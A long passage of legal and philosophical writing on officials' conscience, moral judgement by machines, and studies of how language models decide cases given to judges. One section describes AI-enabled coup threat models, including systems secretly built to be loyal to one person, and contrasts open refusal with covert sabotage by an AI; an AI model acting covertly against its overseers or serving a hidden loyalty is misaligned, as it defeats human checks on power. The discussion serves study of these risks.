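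*Resistance Lawyering* describes abolitionist lawyers who took another approach within the same system. They used the few procedures the 1850 Act allowed to keep their clients free and to obstruct the Act as far as they could.

### Radbruch and the Nazi informers

Before the Nazi period, the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch believed that a bad law was still law and that resisting it was a matter for each person's conscience. He had changed his mind by 1946, when he wrote an essay translated as Radbruch (2006), *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*. In it, he blamed the slogan "a law is a law" for leaving German lawyers defenceless against criminal statutes.

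His solution, now called Radbruch's formula, has two parts. Enacted law takes priority even when it is unjust, unless its conflict with justice reaches "such an intolerable degree" that it has to give way. Where lawmakers deliberately betray equality, which he regarded as the core of justice, what they enact is not law at all. He wanted a higher court or the legislature to strike down such statutes, rather than individual judges acting alone, because people need to know where they stand and he counted that certainty as part of justice.

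Radbruch discussed the case of Puttfarken, a justice department clerk who had reported a merchant named Göttig for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court sentenced Göttig to death, and he was executed. After the war another court sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the judges who had condemned Göttig were murderers. Radbruch saw a difficulty in punishing such judges. If they had been trained to believe that only enacted law counted, they may not have intended to pervert the law by applying it. They could also plead that refusing would have put their lives at risk. Radbruch called this a "painful" defence, because he thought a judge should aim at justice even if it meant losing his life.

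Hart discussed a similar case in the same essay as his example of vehicles in the park. In 1944 a woman who wanted to be rid of her husband reported him for insulting Hitler while home on leave from the army. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court convicted the wife of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. Hart believed the court had done this by declaring a Nazi statute invalid, and he disliked the method. He preferred either to let her go unpunished or to pass an openly retrospective law and admit that this sacrificed an important principle. He also thought Radbruch attached far too much importance to whether a rule is valid. A law can be valid and still be "too evil to be obeyed", and everyone can understand that criticism without first settling what law is.

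Lon Fuller (1958), replying to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that Hart had overlooked the "morality of order", a kind of morality that law cannot exist without. Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, explains that Fuller meant principles such as making laws clear, general and prospective, and complains that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer.

Hart had also misunderstood the case. Dyzenhaus, in *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited*, reports that the court in Bamberg did not strike down the Nazi statutes. It called them grossly unfair but valid, held that the military judges had been bound to apply them, and convicted the wife because she had had no duty to inform. In a very similar case in 1952, the Federal Supreme Court held instead that the military court had misapplied the regime's own statute. The court reasoned that the remarks had to be public, and that a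 husband talking to his wife would not normally expect her to repeat them. It also found the death sentence out of all proportion to a private conversation.

This later ruling supports Wendel more than Radbruch, because it suggests that an honest reading of the statute would have protected the husband. A University of Wisconsin–Madison summary of Wendel's book recommends fidelity to law for the same reason, because it gives lawyers a principled basis for resisting abuse when a democracy is in decline. But the military judges were under pressure to suppress all criticism of the regime. Their office alone had not given them a motive to read the statute honestly, so a judge in that position needed some motive of his own.

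A judge also needs to know what to do when an honest reading of the law doesn't help. *Radbruch and Hart on the Grudge Informer* (2002) argues that Hart never dealt with this problem, although it was Radbruch's main concern. A citizen can disobey a law she decides is too evil to obey, but a judge who agrees with her still has to write a judgment.

### How officials act on conscience

Most legal systems give a judge with moral objections ways to act on them without defying the law. An appeal judge can dissent, as McLean did in *Prigg*. The majority's decision stands, but later courts can read the argument against it. A judge who cannot be impartial can recuse herself, or step aside so that a colleague can hear the case. She can also resign to avoid all such cases. However, an antislavery judge who resigned in 1850 would have freed nobody, and a resignation may give the seat to someone with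 fewer scruples.

Mercy lets an official spare someone without denying that the law was broken. Cassell could only ask the president for mercy, and Angelos stayed in prison until 2016. President Trump pardoned him in 2020. Police officers show a more ordinary kind of mercy when they let moderate speeding pass. Simon quotes a description of the good policeman as someone who recognises that "law is not the sole measure of morality" but will still use force against people who deserve it. Smith's *No judicial drones* describes a 2025 study of twelve British judges, in which one said similarly that judges get the job for being able to see when "logic is taking you in a direction that you shouldn't be going".

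Jurors have a stronger power, called jury nullification. They can acquit a defendant they believe is guilty if they think the law or its punishment is unjust. Some northern juries in the 1850s refused to convict people who had helped fugitive slaves. Simon complains that Wendel treats nullification as plain lawlessness, even though its creators meant juries to help judge the law.

An official can also refuse to carry out an order. Daniel Bibb, a prosecutor in Manhattan, spent two years investigating a case and concluded that the defendants were innocent. His superiors told him to present the case against them anyway. He did, but in his own word "threw" it by sharing his strategy with the defence and not attacking witnesses he thought truthful. Luban praised him, but Wendel thought he had shown disrespect for the legal system, because the decision belonged to his superiors, who presumably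 had the same evidence. Simon points out that Bibb denied his superiors had decided in good faith. Wendel's complaint seems stronger against how Bibb acted than against his wish not to help convict innocent people. Unlike losing on purpose, an open refusal would have let others check his reasons. Simon also sees secrecy as a drawback, but one that other considerations can outweigh.

### Prejudiced consciences

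Puttfarken also acted on personal conviction. He told the court that he had informed on Göttig because he believed in National Socialism. Jeremy Bentham warned that talk of natural law encourages a man to take up arms "against any law whatever that he happens not to like", which can include laws that protect others.

Juries have acquitted murderers because jurors put their own convictions above the law. In 1919 a French jury freed the man who had assassinated the socialist politician Jean Jaurès, reportedly because the jurors thought he had done the country a favour. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a black boy of 14. The men later told a magazine that they had killed him. The law against murder was adequate, and following it would have required the jurors to weigh the evidence fairly. A machine that did so would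 have served Till's family better than the jury did.

Simon replies to such examples that he never meant to license private opinions. He wants lawyers to act on ideas of justice that they can defend "in terms of legal authority and public values", and to answer for unreasonable judgements. No one could defend the Till verdict in those terms, but juries don't give reasons, so nobody could make these jurors justify it. A better reply is that the county had chosen its jury badly. It drew jurors from the electoral roll and kept black residents off it, so the verdict depended only on the consciences of white men. Fairer selection would have been a remedy without giving up juries.

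Defenders of nullification can also argue that an acquittal only spares people, so jurors cannot use it to punish those they dislike. That is true of the defendant, but when juries will not convict killers, the people who live among those killers lose the law's protection. The argument works best when the danger comes from the state itself, as it did for people who sheltered fugitive slaves.

### Orders that need many hands

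A ruler who gives an unjust order usually needs many people to carry it out. Congress relied on commissioners and marshals to enforce the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, and commanded ordinary citizens to help. Anyone who hid a fugitive or obstructed a capture faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. Each of these people could refuse, and the penalties suggest that Congress expected some of them to.

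Many people do not refuse. Radbruch reports the case of Kleine, an executioner's assistant who took part in 931 executions in under a year and earned 26,433 marks, although he could have withdrawn at any time for health or other reasons. Radbruch thought that judges, not executioners, had a duty to check whether a sentence was lawful. Officials in peaceful democracies can be just as compliant, as in the Dutch benefits affair, when the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud. Refusal is an unreliable check on power, but a ruler can never be sure it will not happen.

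If software did the work of the commissioner and the marshal, a ruler would no longer have to worry that they might refuse. Anthropic raises this concern in the constitution it has published for its language model, Claude. People who seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and employees to cooperate, and replacing them with AI might remove that check. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a similar case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and add that someone might secretly build a system to be loyal to one person.

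In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents that refuse to break the law for the people they work for, rather than "AI henchmen" that would. This is close to Wendel's ethics, in that the agent owes more to the law than to its employer. Such an agent would obstruct a minister who wanted to ignore a court order, but it would not have obstructed enforcement of the Fugitive Slave Act once the courts had upheld it. It might not have saved the German husband either, because Nazi courts had stretched the word "public" to cover very small circles of people, and an agent that learned the law from their judgments could have done the same.

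Anthropic wants Claude to support checks on power whether or not the law requires them, and to consider what those checks are for. When Claude refuses a task, it may object openly, but it may not lie to the people overseeing it or sabotage their work. It could therefore decline to present Bibb's case, but could not pretend to present it and lose on purpose. Wendel draws roughly the same line for lawyers.

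A refusal built into a machine still differs from one that depends on people. Officials' consciences vary, and though some are bad, in a group of a thousand a few people will probably refuse an order that the rest accept. Copies of one model are likely to respond in much the same way, so a single mistake in training could make all of them obey. Whoever controls the training may also be able to remove the refusal, whereas no government can retrain all its officials overnight. Suppose a minister wanted to reject every benefit appeal from a town that had voted against her. At present she would need the help of dozens of officials, any one of whom could refuse or call a newspaper. If one program handled the appeals, she might need only the engineer who maintains it.

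## Can a machine make a moral judgement?

An official who refuses an order to reject every appeal from one town has made a moral judgement. If a language model refused the same order, it might have judged the order wrong, or it might only have produced the words that someone who judged it wrong would write. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether these differ, and about what a machine would need to make a moral judgement.

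### Davis's three claims

Joshua Davis, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that humans have a lasting role in legal practice because it requires moral judgement, moral judgement requires a first-person perspective, and AI cannot have such a perspective. He presents this as the start of an argument and does not try to prove any of the three claims.

The claim about legal practice is the safest, since all the main schools of legal philosophy accept it for at least part of a judge's work.

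Davis begins his case for the first-person perspective with David Hume's observation that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Knowing that a claimant spent ten days in hospital, and that her sister was free to post the form, doesn't settle how much effort an office should expect of her without a premise about fairness. Davis pictures fact and value as two lines at right angles, so a machine could travel any distance along one without moving along the other, since "increasing zero by any factor or exponent still leaves zero".

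But Hume's gap exists in human reasoning too. An official cannot deduce what is fair from a hospital record any more than a computer can. She brings values she learned from her parents, teachers and colleagues. A language model also has a source of values, because its developers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what is fair.

Davis would answer that those values come from people. An AI system can work out intermediate ends. For example, if an office told it to decide appeals fairly, it might conclude that it should ask for hospital records. But people have to supply the ultimate end. They can give the system general principles, or they can give it examples of right decisions and let it find the pattern. They might also have it adjust principles and examples against each other until they agree, a method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.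 People would still have to supply the principles, the examples and a rule for settling conflicts between them. Davis expects such a system to go wrong when circumstances change, when moral values change, or when the people who taught it were mistaken.

Officials' values also come from other people, contain mistakes and go out of date. Davis accepts that the ultimate sources of a person's preferences may be a mystery, and he quotes the writer Sam Harris, who says of his own choices, "I cannot choose what I choose." Borrowed values therefore cannot disqualify a machine from moral judgement without also disqualifying most people. Any real difference between the two must lie in what people can do with their values once they have them.

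In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks proposes that to make a moral judgement, one has to be able to step back from one's own aims and ask, "yes, but would it be good?" Someone who treated every moral question as a question about maximising happiness would never make a moral judgement in this sense, because he could not ask whether maximising happiness was right. A system that only predicts what people would call right has the same limitation, and might also freeze the moral opinions of one time and place.

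Sparks finds the same problem in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some of its actions. The system learns to pursue the reward but cannot question it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out unsure what people want and learn by watching them. Sparks thinks this is an improvement, but not enough. Majorities have wanted to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or sex, and a machine certain of such a preference should still be able to ask whether to satisfy it. He doesn't know how to build such a machine, but he sees "no reason to think building machines that make moral judgments is impossible".

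Sparks's test concerns how a system treats its own aims, and it doesn't mention experience. He says that without the ability it tests for, people would be like animals. Many animals presumably have experiences, so experience cannot be enough for moral judgement.

Davis thinks moral judgement probably requires experience. If moral claims only express desires, somebody has to have the desires. If they can be true or false, he still expects that one can recognise their truth only from a subject's point of view, because no scientific instrument detects wrongness. He acknowledges that some philosophers regard moral facts as a kind of natural fact, but sets their view aside. He also quotes the philosopher John Searle, who held that things can be important only to a conscious being.

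Searle's point explains why the claimant matters. She was frightened and ill, and without the money she may go hungry. But it doesn't follow that whoever decides her appeal must be able to feel those things. Davis could say that a judge who has never gone hungry still knows what it is to suffer, and can imagine hunger from that. That is plausible, but he gives no argument that only someone who has suffered can learn how much hunger matters.

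### Can science explain a point of view?

Davis claims that AI cannot have a first-person perspective. He argues that science seems able to explain fully how computers work, but has not explained consciousness, free will or the sense of being a single self. On free will, he discusses Benjamin Libet's experiments from the 1980s, in which people flexed their wrists whenever they chose. Libet recorded brain activity that began well before they were aware of deciding. In further experiments, people seemed able to cancel the movement late in the process. Davis leaves open what this means for free will, but he observes that a judge who learns that her choices have prior causes is no closer to knowing what to decide, and still has to deliberate as though the choice were hers.

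He makes a similar point about the self. Some scientists describe the brain as a set of parts that compete for control, with no central self in charge. A judge cannot do much with that information, because it leaves out the person who would have to act on it.

These are good reasons to think that science leaves something out, but weaker reasons to think that computers lack it. As far as scientists can tell, brains are physical systems too. If people have a point of view that science cannot explain, science's failure to find one in a computer doesn't show that the computer has none. Davis accepts that computers may one day have subjective experience and says that nobody knows what conditions would produce it. His evidence therefore better supports the conclusion that nobody knows whether AI can make moral judgements than the conclusion that it cannot. In *Law Without Mind*, Davis remarks that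 computers seem to end up doing anything we can conceive of them doing, but he finds it "much harder to conceive" of them making substantive moral judgements.

### The Chinese Room

In his best-known argument about machines, as Davis recounts it, Searle imagines sitting in a locked room, knowing only English, while people pass in texts in Chinese. He follows English instructions for matching the shapes of the characters and produces answers that would fool a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle thought a computer doesn't understand either, because it manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean. The person in the room could write a reasoned decision on our claimant's appeal in fluent Chinese without knowing that the case involved illness.

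Searle concluded that simulating a mind is not enough to have one. He regarded consciousness as a biological feature of the brain, but he didn't deny that a computer might one day be conscious.

Functionalists reject this because they define a mental state by its causes, its effects on other mental states, and the behaviour it leads to. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature wince and avoid the source of the injury. On this view, a system with the right organisation understands, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can say that the room as a whole understands Chinese, and that the person inside is only one component, like a group of neurons in a brain. Searle replied that he could memorise the instructions, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

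Davis reports that neither side has persuaded the other, and suspects this is because nobody knows how a brain gives rise to a mind. Under functionalism, understanding requires the right internal organisation as well as the right answers, so even a functionalist could examine a particular language model and conclude that it understands nothing.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged the assumption that people have something extra that machines lack, arguing that consciousness, as most of us picture it, is a kind of illusion. Davis objects that only a conscious being can have an illusion. This answers the crudest version of Dennett's claim well, though Davis admits that people disagree about what the claim means. Avery suggests that people would still differ from machines even if Dennett were right, because people "inhabit the illusion". They treat reasons as their own and accept praise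 and blame, whereas AI systems, in his experience, do not profess to do so. But a language model's statements about itself depend heavily on how its developers trained it. If they trained a model to accept blame gracefully, its acceptance would be poor evidence that it felt responsible, and a model's denials are no better as evidence that it doesn't. Avery himself mentions the possibility that AI is already conscious and that we have failed to notice.

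### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that something can be wrong with a killing even when the target is a lawful one. They give the example of a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, and the enemy in a just war happens to belong to it. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. They then imagine a sociopathic soldier who has no hatred but is not moved at all by moral reasons. They think an autonomous weapon would be like the sociopath, since it could not take anything as a reason, and that people should be as uneasy about deploying it as about deploying an army of sociopaths.

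Purves and colleagues also argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a computer to follow. This objection is strong against a system that compares excuses for a late appeal with a fixed list, but weaker against a language model, which doesn't need a list. Their other argument, that a machine can't act for the right reasons, would apply even to a machine that never chose a wrong target. They accept that other considerations could outweigh this argument, for example if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

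Most people would be appalled by a judge who passed the correct sentence because he despised the defendant's race. They could not trust him with the next defendant, and they would also object to the contempt itself. A machine may be unreliable, but if it has no attitudes, it has no contempt. A closer comparison is a sociopathic benefits official who feels nothing for claimants but applies the good-cause standard scrupulously because she wants to keep her job. Many claimants would prefer her to a warm-hearted but careless colleague. Her motives would matter more if she were their friend. In a benefits office, people mainly need her to notice the relevant considerations and weigh them correctly, and she might do that without caring about the claimants.

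Motives are also hard to detect. If the scrupulous official never mentioned her indifference, claimants would not find out about it and an appeal court would not ask.

### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi tries to avoid these disputes about minds. He means his argument to hold even if an AI judge never makes a mistake and understands every word it writes. He borrows Dennett's Martian, who knows the position of every particle and can predict everything people will do. He then invents a "syntax monster", which predicts future texts from the patterns of characters in existing ones. Each can predict, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have written, and the people in its imaginary world decide to let it judge cases instead.

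The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain characters tend to follow certain others in legal documents. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably walk away "with a chuckle", because this answer doesn't justify the order at all. A human judge's reasons may be bad, but they are at least attempts to justify a decision. Nothing similar would be lost if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts the market, because nobody expects a forecast to rest on a justification.

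The monster's judgment contains reasons, since it matches the human one word for word. Volokh judges a system by its output, so he thinks persuasive reasons are enough, even if they don't explain how the machine reached its result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the monster's reasons played no part in its decision and that a bystander could have supplied them afterwards. In many cases, several outcomes are defensible and nobody knows in advance which is right. He argues that the court's choice is then right partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons. A human judge could reconsider each of the machine's cases from the beginning, but that would make the machine's decision redundant.

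Human judges may not know why they decide as they do. A well-known but much-disputed study linked harsher rulings to judges who had not eaten lunch. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concedes that, as far as observers can tell, a judge's stated reasons may be as unrelated to her decision as a machine's are to its own. But he says we only suspect this disconnect in judges, whereas we know it exists in machines. He adds that the objection would discredit human courts without making machines any better.

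That reply only partly succeeds. If judges also lack genuine reasons, that counts against their courts, but it also weakens the case for preferring judges to machines. Ebrahimi Afrouzi is more worried about juries, which give no reasons at all. He suggests that each juror may still have a reason of the right kind, or that jurors decide only facts. If neither answer succeeds, he would limit his argument to trials without juries.

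The argument also depends on Ebrahimi Afrouzi's assumption that every relevant kind of AI, present or future, only predicts from correlations. He dismisses anything else as science fiction. His example is software that flags hate speech by predicting which posts people would flag. He cites an experiment by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, who found that people are more lenient when asked whether a post breaks a rule against hate speech than when asked whether it contains hate speech. Software trained on answers to the question about the rule was better at matching people's judgements of whether the rule had been broken. In his view, this training only made the software better at prediction.

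But "prediction" describes the task that developers set a system, not how the system does it. A pupil who has to predict the answers at the back of a maths book may do best by learning to do the sums. Similarly, a model that has to predict how good officials decide late appeals may do best by keeping track of what they consider, such as how weak the claimant was and whether her sister could reach a postbox. If those considerations produced the model's decision, then "she was too weak to go out" would be part of the true explanation, and Tom's chuckle would be unwarranted. The model's written reasons cannot show whether they did, because the model could have composed those reasons separately. One could test this by changing one fact at a time, such as moving the sister abroad, and checking whether the decision changes as the stated reasons imply it should.

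Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that tracking a consideration is not the same as treating it as a justification. That may be so, but he would then have to say what the model lacks. If it lacks a subject who accepts the reason as its own, his argument depends on the claims about minds that he set out to avoid.

If his argument is right, some existing practices are also wrong, such as payment orders in which a judge pastes a program's output into a judgment. He exempts traffic lights and breathalysers, because the demand comes from the law and the device only supplies a fact. A program that reports that an appeal arrived on day 31 is arguably like a breathalyser, but one that decides whether the claimant had good cause is not.

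### Seeing the person

In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) describes moral perception as seeing other people as beings with inner lives who matter. A parent who feels a child shiver, for example, will reach for a blanket without first reasoning about what cold children need. Following the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, van Grunsven thinks people can fail at moral perception and can also improve. Non-autistic people have often misread the way autistic people express themselves as meaningless, but a parent can learn to read an autistic child better. Judges need the same skill. Van Grunsven cites the legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar, who argues that meeting a citizen face to face can make a judge briefly set aside the law's general categories.

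Van Grunsven doubts that a machine could do this because of enactivism, a theory in cognitive science that treats perceiving as something living bodies do. A hungry animal sees an apple as something to eat because it has needs. A system without needs would have no stake in the world, so nothing in a case would stand out to it as important. She contrasts this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that perception is a separate module that supplies information to the rest of the mind. On Fodor's view, it is easier to imagine a computer taking over the judging. In the 1980s, a company called General Robotics Corporation proposed replacing human jurors with a "cold, dead, robot jury".

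Van Grunsven admits that judges often misperceive people. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, yet employers won 92 per cent of the court cases in the ten years after it took effect. That figure alone doesn't show how many of those wins were due to judges' perceptions and how many to weak claims or narrow legal definitions. Van Grunsven warns, though, that companies selling AI have an interest in treating human perception as only a source of bias.

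Van Grunsven's argument is strongest where people meet in person. The official who decides a late benefit appeal usually has only a form and a letter, so anything lost by not meeting the claimant was lost before computers were introduced. She also objects that AI has to turn people into quantifiable data, but this describes a risk score better than it describes a language model that reads the claimant's own words. Still, a letter contains only what its writer thought to include. An official who met the claimant might notice that she was still short of breath and ask how she had managed the stairs, which a model with only the letter would have no reason to ask.

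### Taking a moral answer on trust

Suppose a model decides appeals well, and an official simply accepts its decisions. Philosophers discuss this kind of deference as moral testimony, which means believing a moral claim because someone else told you it is true. Alison Hills gives an example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. The friend is trustworthy, so Eleanor believes her.

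Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about a similar case. Hills thinks one person cannot simply pass this understanding to another. Without it, Eleanor can do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Other philosophers, including Paulina Sliwa, defend moral testimony. People sensibly ask for advice when their own interests might bias their judgement, and someone who refuses all advice can do great harm. An official who knows she is impatient with claimants who remind her of her brother has good reason to check her decision against something else.

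It is hard to know which moral adviser to trust, because checking moral advice takes moral judgement, whereas a weather forecast can be checked against the weather. An official who has stopped using her own moral judgement will be less able to notice when the model goes wrong.

If the official accepts the answer "no good cause" and the claimant asks why, she can only repeat it. If the next claimant's sister lives abroad, the official won't know whether that should change the result. A model that gives reasons can help, because an official who studies them and tests them on other cases may come to understand the decision herself, as she might from a textbook. Hills's argument counts against deferring to a bare answer, but much less against learning from a good explanation.

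The law already relies on deference. Officials follow manuals, and lower courts follow higher ones, often without asking whether the rule is fair. But somebody wrote the manual or the judgment and could be asked to defend it. When an official defers to a language model about a new kind of excuse, nobody may ever have thought about whether that excuse should count.

### If the machine were conscious

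If a language model turned out to be conscious, Davis's claim that AI cannot have a first-person perspective would be false. Most of the other objections would still apply. The person in Searle's room is conscious but doesn't understand Chinese, so a conscious machine would still have to understand what its symbols mean. To meet the objection from Purves and his colleagues, it would also have to respond to moral reasons as reasons, which some conscious people, such as the sociopathic soldier, apparently do not.

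Ebrahimi Afrouzi says his argument is compatible with conscious machines, provided that they still decide by correlation. A conscious program that saw only letters would miss the claimant's shortness of breath, and one with a body and needs of its own might become as prejudiced as the judges van Grunsven criticises. A machine's consciousness also wouldn't help an official who defers to it. Eleanor deferred to a conscious friend and still didn't understand why eating meat was wrong.

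A conscious machine would also raise the question of what its users owe it. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) discusses the worry that robots will lack mental capacities, such as empathy, that people rely on to make moral decisions. A machine that really had empathy could presumably suffer. A benefits office that made such a machine read thousands of letters a day from sick and frightened people would have to consider what it owed the machine as well as the claimants.

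## How do language models decide the cases that judges were given?

Legal scholars have given judges different versions of the same case to test whether anything besides the law influences their decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated one of these experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They later repeated another with GPT-5. In both, the model followed the law more closely than the judges had. This might make the models better judges, or it might show that following the law closely is only part of a judge's job.

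### A war crimes appeal

In the first experiment, reported in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, had been the most senior officer in the Yugoslav army and had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. The appeal depended on whether someone who aids war crimes is guilty only if he "specifically directed" his help towards them.

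Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and the rest read one that did, which supported reversal. They also replaced Perišić with one of two fictional defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and had helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war, while Borislav Vuković showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The experimenters treated these differences as legally irrelevant, although Posner and Saran concede that a judge might take remorse as a clue to what Horvat had originally intended.

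A formalist judge would follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's character. The federal judges did nearly the opposite. They upheld Vuković's conviction more often than Horvat's, and the precedent had no detectable effect in the expected direction. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, who followed the precedent and paid little attention to character.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It could not process the whole file at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. When the precedent supported conviction, it upheld 49 of 50 convictions, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. It disagreed most with the judges over Horvat when the precedent was against him. GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, and about nine in ten students upheld it too, but most of the judges reversed it.

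Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a competent but formalist judge. Its record looks weaker when the precedent favoured the defendant, because it was only 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction and still upheld about three-quarters of them. They suspect that it is biased towards upholding convictions because appeal courts uphold most decisions. The results for human judges are also uncertain, since only 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, or about eight for each.

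None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations. This experiment therefore offers some evidence that judges give reasons unconnected to their decisions, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi argued we merely suspect. Three judges wrote explanations that supported the opposite result from the one they chose. GPT-4o never did this, though the judges had to finish within an hour.

Posner and Saran ran the case 14 more times with other models and settings, and in 12 of those runs the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Only GPT-4.1 came closer to the judges. Llama 4 Scout, which could read the full file, was more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that could also read the full file, followed the precedent regardless of sympathy and ended up further from the judges than GPT-4o had.

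### Asking a model to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried six ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide as the judges had. When they asked how 25 judges would vote, GPT-4o predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in each of three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. When they added to the prompt that real judges consider sympathy, its answer mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but gave it no weight.

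Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's 1949 story, in which trapped cave explorers kill and eat one of their party and five imaginary judges disagree about whether to convict the survivors. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a legal realist, it gave policy reasons for the result that precedent already supported.

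Telling GPT-4o that it was a subject in a social science experiment made no difference. The defendant's character affected its decisions only when it played a legal scholar reviewing the trial court's work. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards behaving like the judges, but by their own description the model agreed more often with the sympathetic man's conviction, and the judges did the opposite.

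Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o learned from judicial opinions that judges only apply the law, because judges rarely write down their nonlegal reasons. Its developers may also have trained it to respect legal rules. To copy the judges, a model would have to let sympathy affect its decisions and then leave that out of its opinions. Posner and Saran doubt that any democracy would accept such a model.

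Newer models have had some success predicting how different judges will decide. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the facts of 110 US Supreme Court cases and a profile of a justice's legal philosophy, without the justice's name. The models predicted the justice's answer correctly 62 per cent of the time on average, and the best reached 71 per cent. Each case appeared once with a justice from the majority and once with a dissenter, so without the profile the models would have scored 50 per cent. With the profile, they correctly predicted 83 per cent of the majority justices' answers but only 41 per cent of the dissenters'.

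### Kansas or Nebraska

American judges seldom hear war crimes appeals, so Posner and Saran (2026) used a car accident case for the second experiment in *Silicon Formalism*. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given this case to 61 federal judges and published the results in 2024. In the case, Beatrice Parker is badly hurt while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

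Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time, because South Dakota courts had decided earlier cases that way. In every version, the accident happened in one state and the friends lived in another. The experimenters also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

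GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and gave the expected answer in all 200 decisions. The judges gave it 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Ten of the 13 judges who had the Wyoming rule followed it, compared with 22 of the 48 who had the South Dakota standard. The size of that difference is uncertain because only 13 judges had the Wyoming rule.

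To check whether GPT-5 had been trained on the original study, Posner and Saran asked it to identify the source of the materials. It failed, several times crediting the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Its decisions also stayed the same when they told it that it was taking part in an experiment.

Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92 per cent of its decisions, GPT-4o in 90, o4-mini in 79, Llama 4 Maverick in 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50. GPT-4.1 followed the standard every time and never followed the rule, so it was not guessing. It may have done so because it always chose the state where both friends lived.

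### Mistake, discretion or justice

Some of the judges departed from the expected answer by mistake. Rodgers moved away after the accident, but the legal test is where people lived when it happened. Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states. GPT-4o made the same error in 12 of its 21 wrong answers, and GPT-5 never made it. Avoiding this error is the strongest point in favour of using a model, since nobody gains when a judge overlooks where a litigant lived.

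Other judges may have used the discretion the standard gave them. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer, because the official commentary says only that the shared home state is "likely" to be the right one. One judge chose Kansas after noting that the friends had rented the car there and Parker had been treated there. Klerman and Spamann thought South Dakota's courts had turned the standard into something close to a rule. If Klerman and Spamann were wrong, only three judges, all in Wyoming, clearly departed from the law, and the gap between judges and machine shrinks considerably.

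Under the standard, GPT-5 chose the shared home state 100 times out of 100, though the law may have left room for another choice. If it did, GPT-5's consistency would be less impressive, because a checklist would have been just as consistent.

The judges may also have wanted to do justice. The file describes Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and the Kansas cap would take away two-thirds of her award. The judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the expected answer required it in 46 per cent. Two Wyoming judges who should have applied it relied on a public policy exception. But the overall pattern is not statistically significant, and a wish to do justice doesn't explain every decision. In South Dakota, 25 judges could have given Parker her full award by following the expected answer, but nine of them applied the cap.

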